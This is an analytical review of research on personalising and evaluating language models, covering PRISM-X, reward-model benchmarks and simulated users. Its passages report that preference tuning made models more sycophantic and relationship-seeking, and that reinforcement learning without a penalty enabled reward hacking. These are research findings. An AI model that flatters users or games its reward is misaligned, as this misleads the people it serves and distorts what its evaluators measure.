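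The formal guarantee is also loose. It allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about $16/k$ for a single list, which is at least 100% unless the list has more than 16 models. The bound is four times as large for a full ranking built by doubling. The evidence that the method works on shorter lists comes from simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users whose rankings of 20 leading Arena models clustered around the Bradley–Terry ranking for one of 20 prompt categories. The global Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability at $k=4$ and $k=5$ when users in a category agreed closely, and only at $k=5$ when they agreed less. The new rankings met the condition at every $k$.

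These simulated groups differ by topic, so the test does not show that real users form large factions with different tastes. The mechanism also assumes that each user has a fixed ranking and always votes according to it. Real users are inconsistent, and the mechanism could count their inconsistent votes as dissatisfaction with the list. It must also select each user's comparisons as the votes come in, so analysts cannot simply apply it to Arena's existing votes.

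### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users, according to its *Model Release Notes*. At the same time, it removed GPT-4o, the previous default for most users, from its consumer apps. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff.

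The next day, chief executive Sam Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage when deciding how long to offer it (post reproduced by Willison). VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that the model soon returned to the menu for all paying customers and that OpenAI promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It added controls for tone and warmth to later models, then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with a short extension for some business and education uses.

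When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. Such rare daily use is relevant to whether a company should keep running an old model, but the figure does not measure how strongly the remaining users preferred GPT-4o or whether the others had switched because they liked the new models better.

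The 0.1% also depends on who could choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, but the announcement does not specify whether the figure is a share of them or of all users. If it is a share of all users and, say, one in twenty paid, then 2% of those with access chose GPT-4o each day. Paying customers also had to select it in place of the default.

The complaints cannot show how common the preference was either. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6–14 August 2025, all with the hashtag #keep4o. People who preferred GPT-5, or had no preference, had little reason to use that hashtag. Some of the early anger may also have been unrelated to taste, because Altman acknowledged in his post that a fault in the system that chose between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" on its first day. If GPT-4o's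 remaining users had compared the two models blind, with some pairs repeated, the results could have separated a stable preference for GPT-4o's responses from attachment to a familiar product.

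## Do people prefer a model trained on their own preferences?

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained a pooled model and a personalised one on the same PRISM ratings, then had participants compare them blind. Any difference between the two should therefore mostly reflect whether the model was trained on pooled or individual preferences. Researchers had previously tested this kind of personalised tuning mostly on simulated users.

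### The four models

The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had generic preference tuning. The pooled model was the base model further tuned with DPO on PRISM's preference pairs, without any information about who made each choice. The personal model was trained on the same pairs with the same settings, but also learned a representation of each participant.

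The fourth model, the prompted model, had no extra tuning but received a description of the participant in its instructions, which is roughly how commercial chatbots personalise their replies. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of this model. It had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the description either listed only demographic facts or also included the participant's stated preferences and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM conversations. All four models had instructions to keep their answers to around 50 words.

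A language model converts each piece of text it receives into a list of numbers. The personal model inserts ten extra lists before the prompt, which correspond to no actual words. Together they form the user's embedding, $e_u$, which is a weighted mix of ten components that all users share:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{u,k}\,V_k$$

Training simultaneously adjusts the components $V_k$, the language model and each user's ten weights $w_{u,k}$, but only the weights are specific to one user.

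The training objective, P-DPO, is easiest to read in two steps. For a pair in which user $u$ preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, define

$$h(u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

This is the quantity inside the DPO loss, except that the policy now also depends on the user. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5. Training then minimises

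$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log \sigma(h(u)) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(h(u_0))\big]$$

The term with $h(u)$ is the individual loss, which uses the embedding of the person who made the choice. The term with $h(u_0)$ uses the generic user's embedding, so it is an ordinary pooled DPO loss. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, which leaves only the pooled loss, to 1, which leaves only the individual loss. Kirk and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, weighting the two equally.

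The personal model pools data across people in its loss, its ten shared components and the weights of the language model. This is sensible, because one person's PRISM ratings are far too few to train a language model. However, the experiment only compares pooled training with partly personalised training, and does not test how a model fitted only to one person would perform.

### What the participants did

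The 530 participants who returned in September 2025 were born in 52 countries and made up about a third of the original sample. They were similar to that sample in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The session took 52 minutes on average, and participants earned £12 an hour.

Each participant completed four trials, one per conversation type. Three types came from PRISM. The fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new, so the tuned models had not been trained on conversations of that type.

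The participant began each trial by writing one prompt, and each of the four models responded. The participant picked their favourite response and, separately, the one that felt most personalised. They then continued talking to all four models side by side for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each model. The researchers gave the models anonymous labels and shuffled their positions in each trial.

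The bidding rules encouraged honest bids. One model would be drawn at random, and a participant whose bid for it was at least as high as the undisclosed cost of a subscription would receive the subscription at that cost. Bidding less than the subscription was worth to them could therefore only lose them something they wanted. The researchers explained afterwards that they could not provide subscriptions.

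Because every participant judged all four models, someone who gives high scores to everything raises all four averages equally.

### A clear gain from tuning and a small one from personalising

| Measure | Prompted | Base | Pooled | Personal | Personal vs pooled, adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of favourite first responses | 17.7% | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | – |
| Odds ratio for favourite first response | 0.80 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 0.054 |
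| Odds ratio for ranking first after the conversation | 0.80 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.31 |
| Rating compared with base, in points | −3.6 | 0 | +4.3 | +5.8 | 0.035 |
| Weekly bid compared with base | −$0.22 | 0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | 0.052 |

The shares exclude trials with technical failures, while the other rows are statistically adjusted for them. An odds ratio of 1.46 means that participants were 1.46 times as likely to pick the personal model's response as the base model's. The p-values in the last column are adjusted for the number of comparisons between models.

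Both tuned models clearly beat the base model on every measure in the table. There was no sign that this advantage was smaller in conversations about emotional wellbeing. Pooled tuning alone produced three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings.

The evidence that the personal model was better than the pooled one is much weaker. The difference in ratings, 1.46 points, was statistically significant, but the differences in bids and first choices narrowly missed the 0.05 significance threshold, and the difference in rankings was well short of it. When Kirk and colleagues converted the rankings into head-to-head contests, the personal model beat the pooled one 51% of the time, with a confidence interval of 49 to 53%. The rating difference is also small compared with the variation in people's scores, which still had a standard deviation of about 22 points after accounting for the participant,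 the model, the type of conversation and technical failures.

Participants were also somewhat inconsistent between measures, as their ratings and bids within a trial agreed on the best model 72% of the time. This noise makes a small difference harder to detect.

The rating difference also depends on how the analysis handles technical failures, which affected 6.7% of conversations. The pooled model failed most often, and failing to answer the opening prompt cost a model about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for this. The published coefficients show what happens when the researchers drop the affected data instead:

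| How the analysis handles failures | Personal minus pooled, in rating points |
|---|---|
| Statistical adjustment (main analysis) | 1.46 |
| Drop the failed conversations | 0.90 |
| Drop every trial with a failure | 0.68 |
| Drop every participant who saw a failure | 0.41 |

The main estimate has a standard error of 0.68 points, so the three smaller differences would probably not be significant. The drop may have occurred because people rated a working model 1.7 points higher for each competitor that failed on the opening prompt, which would have benefited the personal model whenever the pooled model failed. The result for first responses is more robust, because the odds of choosing the personal model were 11 to 24% higher than for the pooled one under every method of handling failures. Personal tuning therefore probably gives a small advantage, at least in the first response, but the advantage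 could be close to zero over a whole conversation.

*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* found a similar pattern on PRISM data using a method that adjusts a model's internal activity instead of retraining it. Separate adjustments for each user predicted preferences more accurately than a single adjustment for the whole population, but the difference was within sampling error (n = 197).

### Could participants tell which model was personalised?

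When participants chose the first response that felt most personalised, the odds ratio compared with the base model was 1.62 for the personal model and 1.51 for the pooled one. The difference between the personal and pooled models was not significant, even though the pooled model had no information about the participants. In 79% of trials, participants' favourite response was also the one they chose as most personalised. People may feel that a response they like was written for them, so a developer cannot use that feeling as evidence that personalisation works.

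Although the prompted model had information about the participant, people chose it as the most personalised less often than the base model. Other research gives some reason to expect poor results from demographic descriptions. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues note in *Beyond Demographics* that language models predict people's judgements of text poorly when prompted with sociodemographic attributes. In PRISM-X, however, the richer profiles did not produce detectably better ratings than demographic facts alone. The larger model also scored 6 points lower than the smaller one.

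Prompted responses were the shortest, and adjusting for length removed their disadvantage in choices and rankings, though not in ratings. Kirk and colleagues warn against generalising about prompting, because they used small open models and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with frontier models. Personal tuning can require little extra computation to run, since it added ten tokens to each input, whereas the prompted versions used 17 to 58 times as many.

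On a scale from 0 to 100, participants also rated how acceptable they found different ways of personalising a chatbot. They were more comfortable with methods that use preferences they have deliberately expressed. Learning from written instructions scored about 76, and learning from ratings of responses, as the personal model does, scored about 73. Full chat histories scored 64, demographics 61, and tracking physical reactions through a camera 36.

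### How much length explains

First responses averaged about 355 characters for the tuned models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. Longer responses were more popular. With four traits of the response held constant, each extra 100 characters went with 57% higher odds of being the favourite. Adjusting for length therefore reduces the advantage of both tuned models over the base model:

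| Measure, compared with base | Pooled, before and after adjusting | Personal, before and after adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for favourite first response | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.46 → 1.14 |
| Odds ratio for ranking first | 1.60 → 1.19 | 1.70 → 1.19 |
| Rating, in points | +4.3 → +2.5 | +5.8 → +3.3 |

Kirk and colleagues take the personal model's advantage over the base model after adjusting for length as a sign that individual embeddings capture preferences beyond length. But the pooled model also keeps an advantage over the base model in rankings and ratings, and that advantage cannot come from knowing the individual. The difference between the personal and pooled models measures the value of personalisation. Adjusting for length leaves that difference almost unchanged for first responses, roughly halves it for ratings and removes it for rankings.

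The first-response result is the most informative of the three because the length of a first response is fixed before the participant reacts to it. A conversation may become longer because the participant is enjoying it, so adjusting for its length could remove part of a genuine preference for the model.

### Tuning made the models more flattering and more personal

The researchers had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on sycophancy, relationship-seeking, specificity and willingness to state an opinion. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a social companion, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant giving concrete answers tailored to the user's situation.

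| Trait | Change in score with tuning | Rating points per extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

The first column compares both tuned models with the base and prompted models. The second gives each trait's association with ratings, holding the other traits and length constant. If these associations were causal, multiplying the columns would give the estimated effect of each trait on the tuned models' ratings, with greater specificity adding about 2.2 points, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. On this rough calculation, specificity contributed more to the gain than the two worrying traits combined.

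Sycophancy and relationship-seeking still matter because people rewarded them in the original ratings, training increased them, and people rewarded them again two years later. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a cycle that could strengthen with each round of training. They point to evidence that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to behave considerately towards others, and that repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI can create emotional attachment. PRISM-X did not measure these long-term effects. GPT-5.4's scores were stable when the researchers repeated the scoring, but this does not show that people would judge the traits the same way.

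The personal model, which was trained on the user's own ratings, had the highest average scores for sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity. Those ratings recorded what the user liked at the time, which may differ from what is good for them over months of use. Sycophancy can also conflict with a shared standard such as honesty.

### Why was the gap between personal and pooled tuning so small?

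PRISM has only about 49 ratings per participant, which may be enough to learn what most people like but too few to learn how one person's preferences differ. Kirk and colleagues call for further work with a larger and denser set of preferences.

Participants' preferences may have changed in the two years since 2023. Changes in different directions would partly cancel out in pooled data, so a delay should harm the personal model more. Participants became more experienced with language models, with the share using them every day rising from 5% to 32%, but their stated preferences were more stable. When shown the instructions they had written for a chatbot in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Nearly half edited the text when invited to, but mostly in small ways. This makes the delay a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the original PRISM study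 found that stated preferences were only weakly related to the reasons people gave for their choices.

The pooled model may have inferred people's preferences from their prompts, which Kirk and colleagues think would be easier if participants returned to the topics and style they had used two years before. One result counts slightly against this explanation. If the pooled model relied on familiar topics, it should lose some of its advantage in conversations about emotional wellbeing, but the researchers detected no such loss. Their estimate was imprecise, though, and allows for a loss of up to about 4 rating points. The model could also have inferred preferences from the style of a prompt, which can carry over to a new topic.

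Most people may want much the same from short answers, such as more detail and more relevance to their situation. Kirk and colleagues had thought that training on people with contradictory wishes might make the model less useful to each of them. They found no such effect, and suggest that preferences have a shared structure that benefits most users. The large gain from pooled tuning fits this. But a small average difference between personal and pooled tuning does not by itself show that tastes are shared, because personal tuning could have helped some participants and harmed others.

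These explanations can all be partly true, but they would support different decisions by a developer:

| If the main cause is | A developer could conclude | An experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Little data per person | Personal tuning may become worthwhile with more feedback | Tune on increasing amounts of data from the same people |
| Changed preferences | Personal data need regular updating | Tune on the 2025 judgements and test soon afterwards |
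| Revealing prompts | A pooled model is enough when users write informative prompts | Give everyone the same short, neutral prompts |
| Shared tastes | A pooled model suits most people for this kind of conversation | Have many people judge the same responses twice |

The last experiment would directly measure how much individual preference there is to learn. PRISM-X did not repeat responses in this way, so its small gap could mean either that there was little to learn or that the personal model failed to learn it.

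The training method could also have limited the gap. Half of the loss was pooled and each person had only ten weights, so the personal model may not have been able to differ much from the average. Training several versions with different values of $\alpha$ and more components would show whether this mattered.

The personal model's small advantage may also not have come from information about the individual. Compared with the pooled model, it had extra input tokens and a different loss, and either could have improved its responses for everyone. A simple control would be to run the personal model with another person's embedding, or with the generic one it already has. If participants liked those responses just as much, the advantage would have come from the training method rather than their own preferences.

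## What does an average win rate miss about a personalised model?

Suppose a personalised model wins 80% of its comparisons with a pooled model for 70% of users, and 20% for the rest. Its average win rate is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

A model that wins 62% of its comparisons for every user has the same average, but it is a modest improvement for everybody. The uneven model is a large improvement for most users and clearly worse for three in ten. If the developer could identify those three in ten and give them the pooled model instead, the average would rise to 71%, counting ties as half-wins.

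An average win rate of 62% tells us little about individual users. As many as 76% of users could have a win rate of only 50% if the model won every comparison for the other 24%. The same uncertainty applies to the personal model's 51% win rate against the pooled model in PRISM-X.

The average also depends on how many comparisons each user supplies. If the dissatisfied 30% of users contribute half of all comparisons, the average drops from 62% to 50%, although nobody's experience has changed. Weighting users equally fixes this, but the uneven and uniform models still both score 62%.

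An evaluator can miss what matters about a personalised model by averaging scores over users, but also by asking a judge the wrong question or by testing the reward model without looking at the responses that users receive.

### Asking which response is better overall

A general judge decides which of two responses is better without considering who asked, so a personalised model can lose the comparison because it did what its user wanted. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gave an early example, using a model personalised by merging the parameters of models trained for different preferences. Ordinary RLHF did better on general helpfulness, while the personalised methods did better on users' stated preferences. Both results are valid, but only the comparison on stated preferences supports a claim about personalisation.

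Asking a language model to rate personalisation directly creates a different problem. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave 100 prompts, with no information about a user, to a 27-billion-parameter model and a much smaller one. In one condition, they told the larger model to write as if it knew the user well. Another language model then rated the responses from 1 to 10.

| Model and instruction | General quality | Personalisation, judge has no user profile | Personalisation, judge has a random profile | Balanced style score |
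|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 5.52 |
| Large model, told to act as if it knows the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 5.42 |
| Large model, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 5.48 |
| Small model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 5.40 |

Faking knowledge of the user lowered the general quality score but raised the personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89. Giving the judge a user profile greatly reduced this inflation but did not eliminate it. The small model also scored lower on personalisation than the large one, although neither had any information about the user, so the ratings partly reflected writing quality.

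The balanced style score stays close to 5.5 in every row. To calculate it, the researchers had the judge rate each response on ten traits, such as how persuasive or casual it was, and then reversed each rating with a probability of one half (a 9 would become a 2). A judge that rates everything highly therefore doesn't raise a model's score on average.

### A benchmark with a known baseline

Spohn and colleagues use the same idea in their Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark (APM). Each simulated user has a writing style, such as enthusiastic or terse, and hidden preferences about responses. A random table $C$ links the two, so enthusiastic writers may want persuasive answers under one table and answers that avoid persuasion under another. A personalisation method can learn the links from feedback on 4,000 training users, but for the 1,000 test users it has to use a short history of each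 user's prompts to infer what that user wants.

If $a_u$ lists a user's writing traits, the product $C a_u$ lists how much the user wants or dislikes each response trait. Let $J(y)$ be the judge's ratings of response $y$ on those traits. The difference in score between responses from models A and B is then

$$S = (C a_u)^\top \big(J(y_A) - J(y_B)\big)$$

The theorem about win rates requires three conditions:

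- Neither model uses the user's history.
- The researchers draw $C$ independently of the user, the prompt and both responses.
- For any given user, the preferences $C a_u$ are exactly as likely as the opposite preferences, $-C a_u$.

Under these conditions, any value of $S$ is as likely as its negative. Suppose the judge rates A's response 8 for persuasiveness and B's response 5. A wins by three points if the user likes persuasion and loses by three if the user dislikes it, and the two cases are equally likely. Each model's expected win rate is therefore exactly 50% if ties count as half-wins, however biased the judge is. It is lower if ties count as losses.

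This gives evaluators a baseline they would otherwise have to estimate. It also removes the benefit of stereotypes, because a model that always answers enthusiastic users enthusiastically will be right under some tables and wrong under others. The guarantee holds on average over tables, so a model can still do well on any one table by chance. In the experiments, which averaged ten tables, the non-personalised models had between 1.01 and 1.04 wins per loss, close to the predicted 1.

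The theorem does not automatically apply to a pooled model tuned on feedback from the same simulated users, because that model's responses would depend on $C$. If most users shared a writing trait, the model could learn what the majority wanted and win more than half its comparisons without reading anyone's history. To isolate the value of individual information, an evaluator would have to balance the traits across users or include a tuned pooled model in the comparison.

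The baseline makes APM less realistic. Someone who writes tersely may want terse answers, and a product that supplied them would serve that person well, but doing so would not raise its APM score on average. A language model wrote the users' histories by rewriting existing prompts, and the researchers fixed the ten response traits in advance. The score also covers only style, so factual errors don't lower it. This omission matters because the most successful method reduced the larger model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by about 10 percentage points.

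That method, called routing, trains a classifier to predict a user's strongest style preference from their history, then adds a matching instruction to the prompt. With a 27-billion-parameter model, scores improved for 1.79 users for every user whose score fell, so 64% of users whose score changed gained and 36% lost. Even when the researchers gave the model each user's true strongest preference, 26% of users whose score changed lost. The benchmark deals with the judge's bias, but its headline ratio still aggregates over users and does not show whether the same users would lose again on other prompts.

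### Averaging over users

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, found a case in which a higher average came with complete failure for some users. They had a language model write several candidate responses to each query and a reward model pick one. Some reward models were pooled across users, and others learned from a single user's history. The tasks came from LaMP and LongLaMP, two collections of real people's texts, including headlines, paper titles and product reviews. The researchers used ROUGE, which measures how many words a response shares with the text the user actually wrote, as a stand-in for the user's true reward.

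Their analysis centres on $\rho_u$, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true rewards for user $u$. The expected quality of the response picked from $N$ candidates is approximately

$$U_u(N) \approx \mu_u + \rho_u\,\sigma_u\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

where $\mu_u$ is the candidates' average quality, $\sigma_u$ is how much their quality varies and $c$ is a constant. If $\rho_u$ is zero, choosing from 30 candidates is no better than taking one at random. Zhang and He say that a reward model has collapsed for a user if $\rho_u$ is below 0.1, which typically happens when it gives nearly the same score to everything.

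The table shows the results for product reviews.

| | Pooled reward model | Personal reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation per user | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Users for whom the reward model collapsed | 0% | 25% |
| Queries with a negative correlation, among the other users | 4% | 19% |
| Effective correlation when choosing between responses to one query | 0.46 | 0.16 |

The personal reward models had the higher mean correlation but picked worse responses. If the correlation was about zero for users whose models collapsed, it must have averaged about 0.57 for the others, which hid the failures in the overall mean.

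Collapse cannot be the whole explanation, because the mean of 0.43 already includes the collapsed users. Each user's correlation combines all of that user's queries, so a reward model can score well by predicting which queries tend to produce high ROUGE scores, even if it cannot choose well between responses to the same query. The effective correlation measures that ability more directly, and the pooled model scored far higher on it. The mean correlation therefore hid differences between queries as well as between users.

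The 25% is only five of 20 users, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. The 20 were also the users with the longest histories, and people with less data might fare worse. Pooling is not always safer, though. For news headlines, the pooled reward model collapsed for 33% of 30 users, while the personal ones collapsed for 20%.

Reward models tended to collapse for users whose candidate responses all had similar ROUGE scores. A poor choice of response hurts these users less because their $\sigma_u$ is smaller, but the loss is not negligible. On product reviews, scores for users whose reward models collapsed still varied about three quarters as much as scores for other users.

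Zhang and He largely fixed the problem by training each personal reward model to predict its own uncertainty as well as a score, which reduces the influence of training examples the model cannot fit. Collapse disappeared in all five tasks, and the average share of queries with a negative correlation dropped from 25% to 6%. The evidence is still indirect, because a user might prefer a response that shares few words with the text they wrote.

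### Scoring the reward model instead of the responses

Many papers on personalisation report reward-model accuracy, the share of a user's held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. This measures a component that users never see. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this accuracy predicts the quality of the responses users do see.

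They studied reward-guided decoding, which steers one shared model as it writes and so avoids tuning a separate model for each user. At each step, the software considers the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r_u(x, y_{<t}v)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $w$ is the weight on the personal reward. The researchers introduced policy accuracy, which is the share of response pairs in which a combined score of this kind, calculated over the whole response, is higher for the preferred response.

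To assess the generated text itself, they built a dataset called Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. In each pair, the preferred response is the researcher's own title for the paper, and the rejected one is another researcher's title for a similar paper. The model writes a title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words it shares with the real one. The table gives results for a shared model with 7 billion parameters. LoRE and PReF are methods of learning personal rewards. In the last column, each reward model scores the responses it helped produce against responses written without it.

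| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Self-judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| Pooled reward model, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
| No reward model | – | – | 45.5 | – |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 | – |

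The pooled reward model was 33 percentage points more accurate than PReF, which did little better than guessing, yet the titles generated with them were almost equally close to the real ones. The token-averaged version had the highest policy accuracy of the four reward models, but its titles were much worse than those the shared model produced without guidance. Across all the methods and model sizes tested, neither kind of accuracy had a positive rank correlation with ROUGE-1.

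The most misleading figures are the win rates judged by the same reward model that guided decoding. With the pooled reward model in both roles, the guided responses won 99.9% of comparisons, but ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point. Such a win rate shows that decoding raised the reward it was designed to raise. Putting examples in the prompt improved the titles more than any reward model did, at least for shared models with 3 billion parameters or more.

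Pref-LaMP shows that a more accurate reward model does not always produce better outputs, but it is a weak test of whether either the accuracy or the outputs reflect individual users' preferences. First, the outputs of several methods were so similar that the reward may have had little influence on the choice of tokens, in which case better reward models would have made little difference. Accuracy might matter more with a different reward weight or steering method. Second, the rejected titles belong to different papers, so a reward model can often identify them by topic without any information about the user. This would explain why a pooled model reached 85% accuracy.

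*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) is a test designed to isolate personal preference and predict the quality of responses. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote one response to meet these requirements and one to avoid them. Human annotators gave the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's requirements and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5. The second kind also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on general qualities such as helpfulness, so the responses in a pair differ in more than personal fit.

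Without the user's requirements, the best reward model chose correctly in 72 to 76% of cases, depending on the subject area. Gemini-3-Flash, which was given the requirements, chose correctly in 98 to 99%. The requirements are therefore clear enough for a judge to apply once it has them, and the hard part is inferring them.

To test whether accuracy predicts response quality, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to improve a small language model, either by picking the best of 16 responses or by reinforcement learning. Another language model then scored the responses against each user's requirements. The rank correlation between accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor. Its correlations were higher than those of two earlier benchmarks, which were between 0.03 and 0.14.

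With only six reward models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy do not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the small number of models. The result also depends heavily on the least accurate model, which was right in only 49 to 59% of cases but ranked second for the quality of the responses it produced. Without it, the correlation for picking responses would rise from 0.26 to 0.70.

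The reinforcement learning results are also harder to interpret because the researchers set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, which makes reward hacking easier. In two subject areas, the untuned model scored 0.12 and 0.14, but training with one of the reward models reduced both scores to below 0.01. A test on fixed pairs of responses cannot show how a reward model will score the unusual responses that such training produces.

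Zhang and He's results suggest that it is more useful to measure correlations on the candidates the reward model has to choose between. In their results, these correlations predicted the quality of the chosen responses to within a few per cent. A developer can do the same by testing a reward model on responses from the system it will steer, but still needs some independent evidence of what each user wants.

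### When an average is the right measure

An average over users is the right measure for a company that must choose one model for everyone and wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible. For that company, the 62% in the opening example is a reason to choose the new model, as long as it accepts the losses for the minority and doesn't claim that the model suits each user. A pooled leaderboard is useful for the same limited purpose.

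Averages also lose little when people mostly want the same things. When Rezk and colleagues tested reward models on PRISM, the pooled model predicted people's choices best, with 78% accuracy, compared with 74% for the best personal method. Each new user supplied only about 15 preferences, so the personal methods had little to learn from. Ma and colleagues attribute the success of reward models without user information to an overlap between what individuals require and what most people value, such as clear structure and practical advice.

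Per-user scores are also much noisier than averages. Suppose the model's true win rate is 62% for every user, and each user makes 20 independent comparisons. By chance alone, the model will win half or fewer of the comparisons for about a fifth of users. An evaluator who counted those users as badly served would be mistaking noise for a real difference between users.

The spread of per-user win rates can distinguish the two cases. With 20 comparisons per user, the standard deviation would be about 11 percentage points for the uniform model and 29 for the model that wins 80% for most users and 20% for the rest. If the observed spread is close to what chance alone would produce, the average describes most users' experience fairly well.

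## Can simulated users or model judges replace the real user?

Experiments with real users, such as PRISM-X, are slow and expensive, so most research on personalisation uses language models in place of people. A simulated user stands in for a particular person, chatting with the model under test and then judging it, while a model judge only scores the responses. Researchers can run either thousands of times, and they know what a simulated user is supposed to want because they supply its profile.

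Researchers often check a simulator by testing whether it reproduces human averages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists the methods earlier simulation studies used to validate their results, including comparisons of mean effects, correlations and distributions of attitudes. A simulator can pass such checks without predicting individuals well. Suppose 60% of users prefer model A to model B, and a simulator picks A for a random 60% of them. Its average is exactly right, but it correctly predicts only 52% of individual choices ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A simulator that picked A for everyone would correctly predict 60% of individual choices, but it would put the share of users who prefer A at 100% instead of 60%.

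### The simulated version of PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. Each simulated participant had a real person's demographics, description of their values and written instructions for a chatbot. There were two main conditions:

- **Transcript condition:** GPT-4o read the four conversations that the participant had actually held, then ranked the models.
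- **Conversation condition:** GPT-4o knew only which type of conversation to hold. It talked to all four models itself, then ranked them.

The researchers compared each simulated ranking with the participant's own using Kendall's tau. For four models, this is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Suppose a participant ranks the models personal, pooled, base, prompted, and the simulator ranks them pooled, personal, prompted, base. The rankings disagree about personal and pooled and about base and prompted, but agree about the other four pairs, so tau is $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

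People are not perfectly consistent either. The researchers measured this by converting each participant's ratings in a trial into a ranking and comparing it with the ranking the participant had given.

| | Transcript condition | Conversation condition | Participants' consistency with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the models' overall human scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Mean Kendall's tau per trial | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
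| Trials with the same favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

The overall correlations are less impressive than they look because they come from only four models, two of them clearly better than the others. A simulator that gave both tuned models the same score and both untuned models the same lower score would have a correlation of 0.94 with how often participants picked each model's first response as their favourite. The transcript condition reached 0.99 but ranked the pooled model above the personal one, whereas participants slightly preferred the personal one. The order of those two models barely affects the correlation, but a developer deciding whether to invest in personal tuning needs to know it.

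At the individual level, a tau of 0.22 means that the simulated and human rankings agreed on about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. The conversation condition agreed on about 56%, which is probably less accurate than predicting the same ranking for everyone. Based on the published odds ratios, always naming the personal model as the favourite would have been right about a third of the time. Predicting the sample's overall order in every trial would have given a mean tau of roughly 0.15 to 0.2. Both predictions require the human results, but the comparison shows that the conversation condition's accuracy is not evidence that it captured how individuals' preferences differ.

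The human benchmark of 0.57 is also a little too strict for the conversation condition. Participants rated and ranked the same conversations within minutes, whereas the simulator judged different conversations. Someone who repeated the whole experiment might be less consistent. This objection doesn't apply to the transcript condition, in which the simulator judged exactly what the participant had seen.

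### Errors that averaging hides

Simulators strongly favoured models that appeared first. Participants ranked each screen position best in 23 to 29% of trials, close to the expected 25%. Simulators ranked the first position best in 33.8% of trials and the last in 15.0% in the transcript condition, and in 44.9% and 7.2% in the conversation condition. Because the researchers shuffled the order, each model benefited about equally often, so the bias largely cancelled out in the overall scores, but it still affects individual trials. Researchers could reduce the bias by having the simulator rank the same transcripts in several orders and averaging the results.

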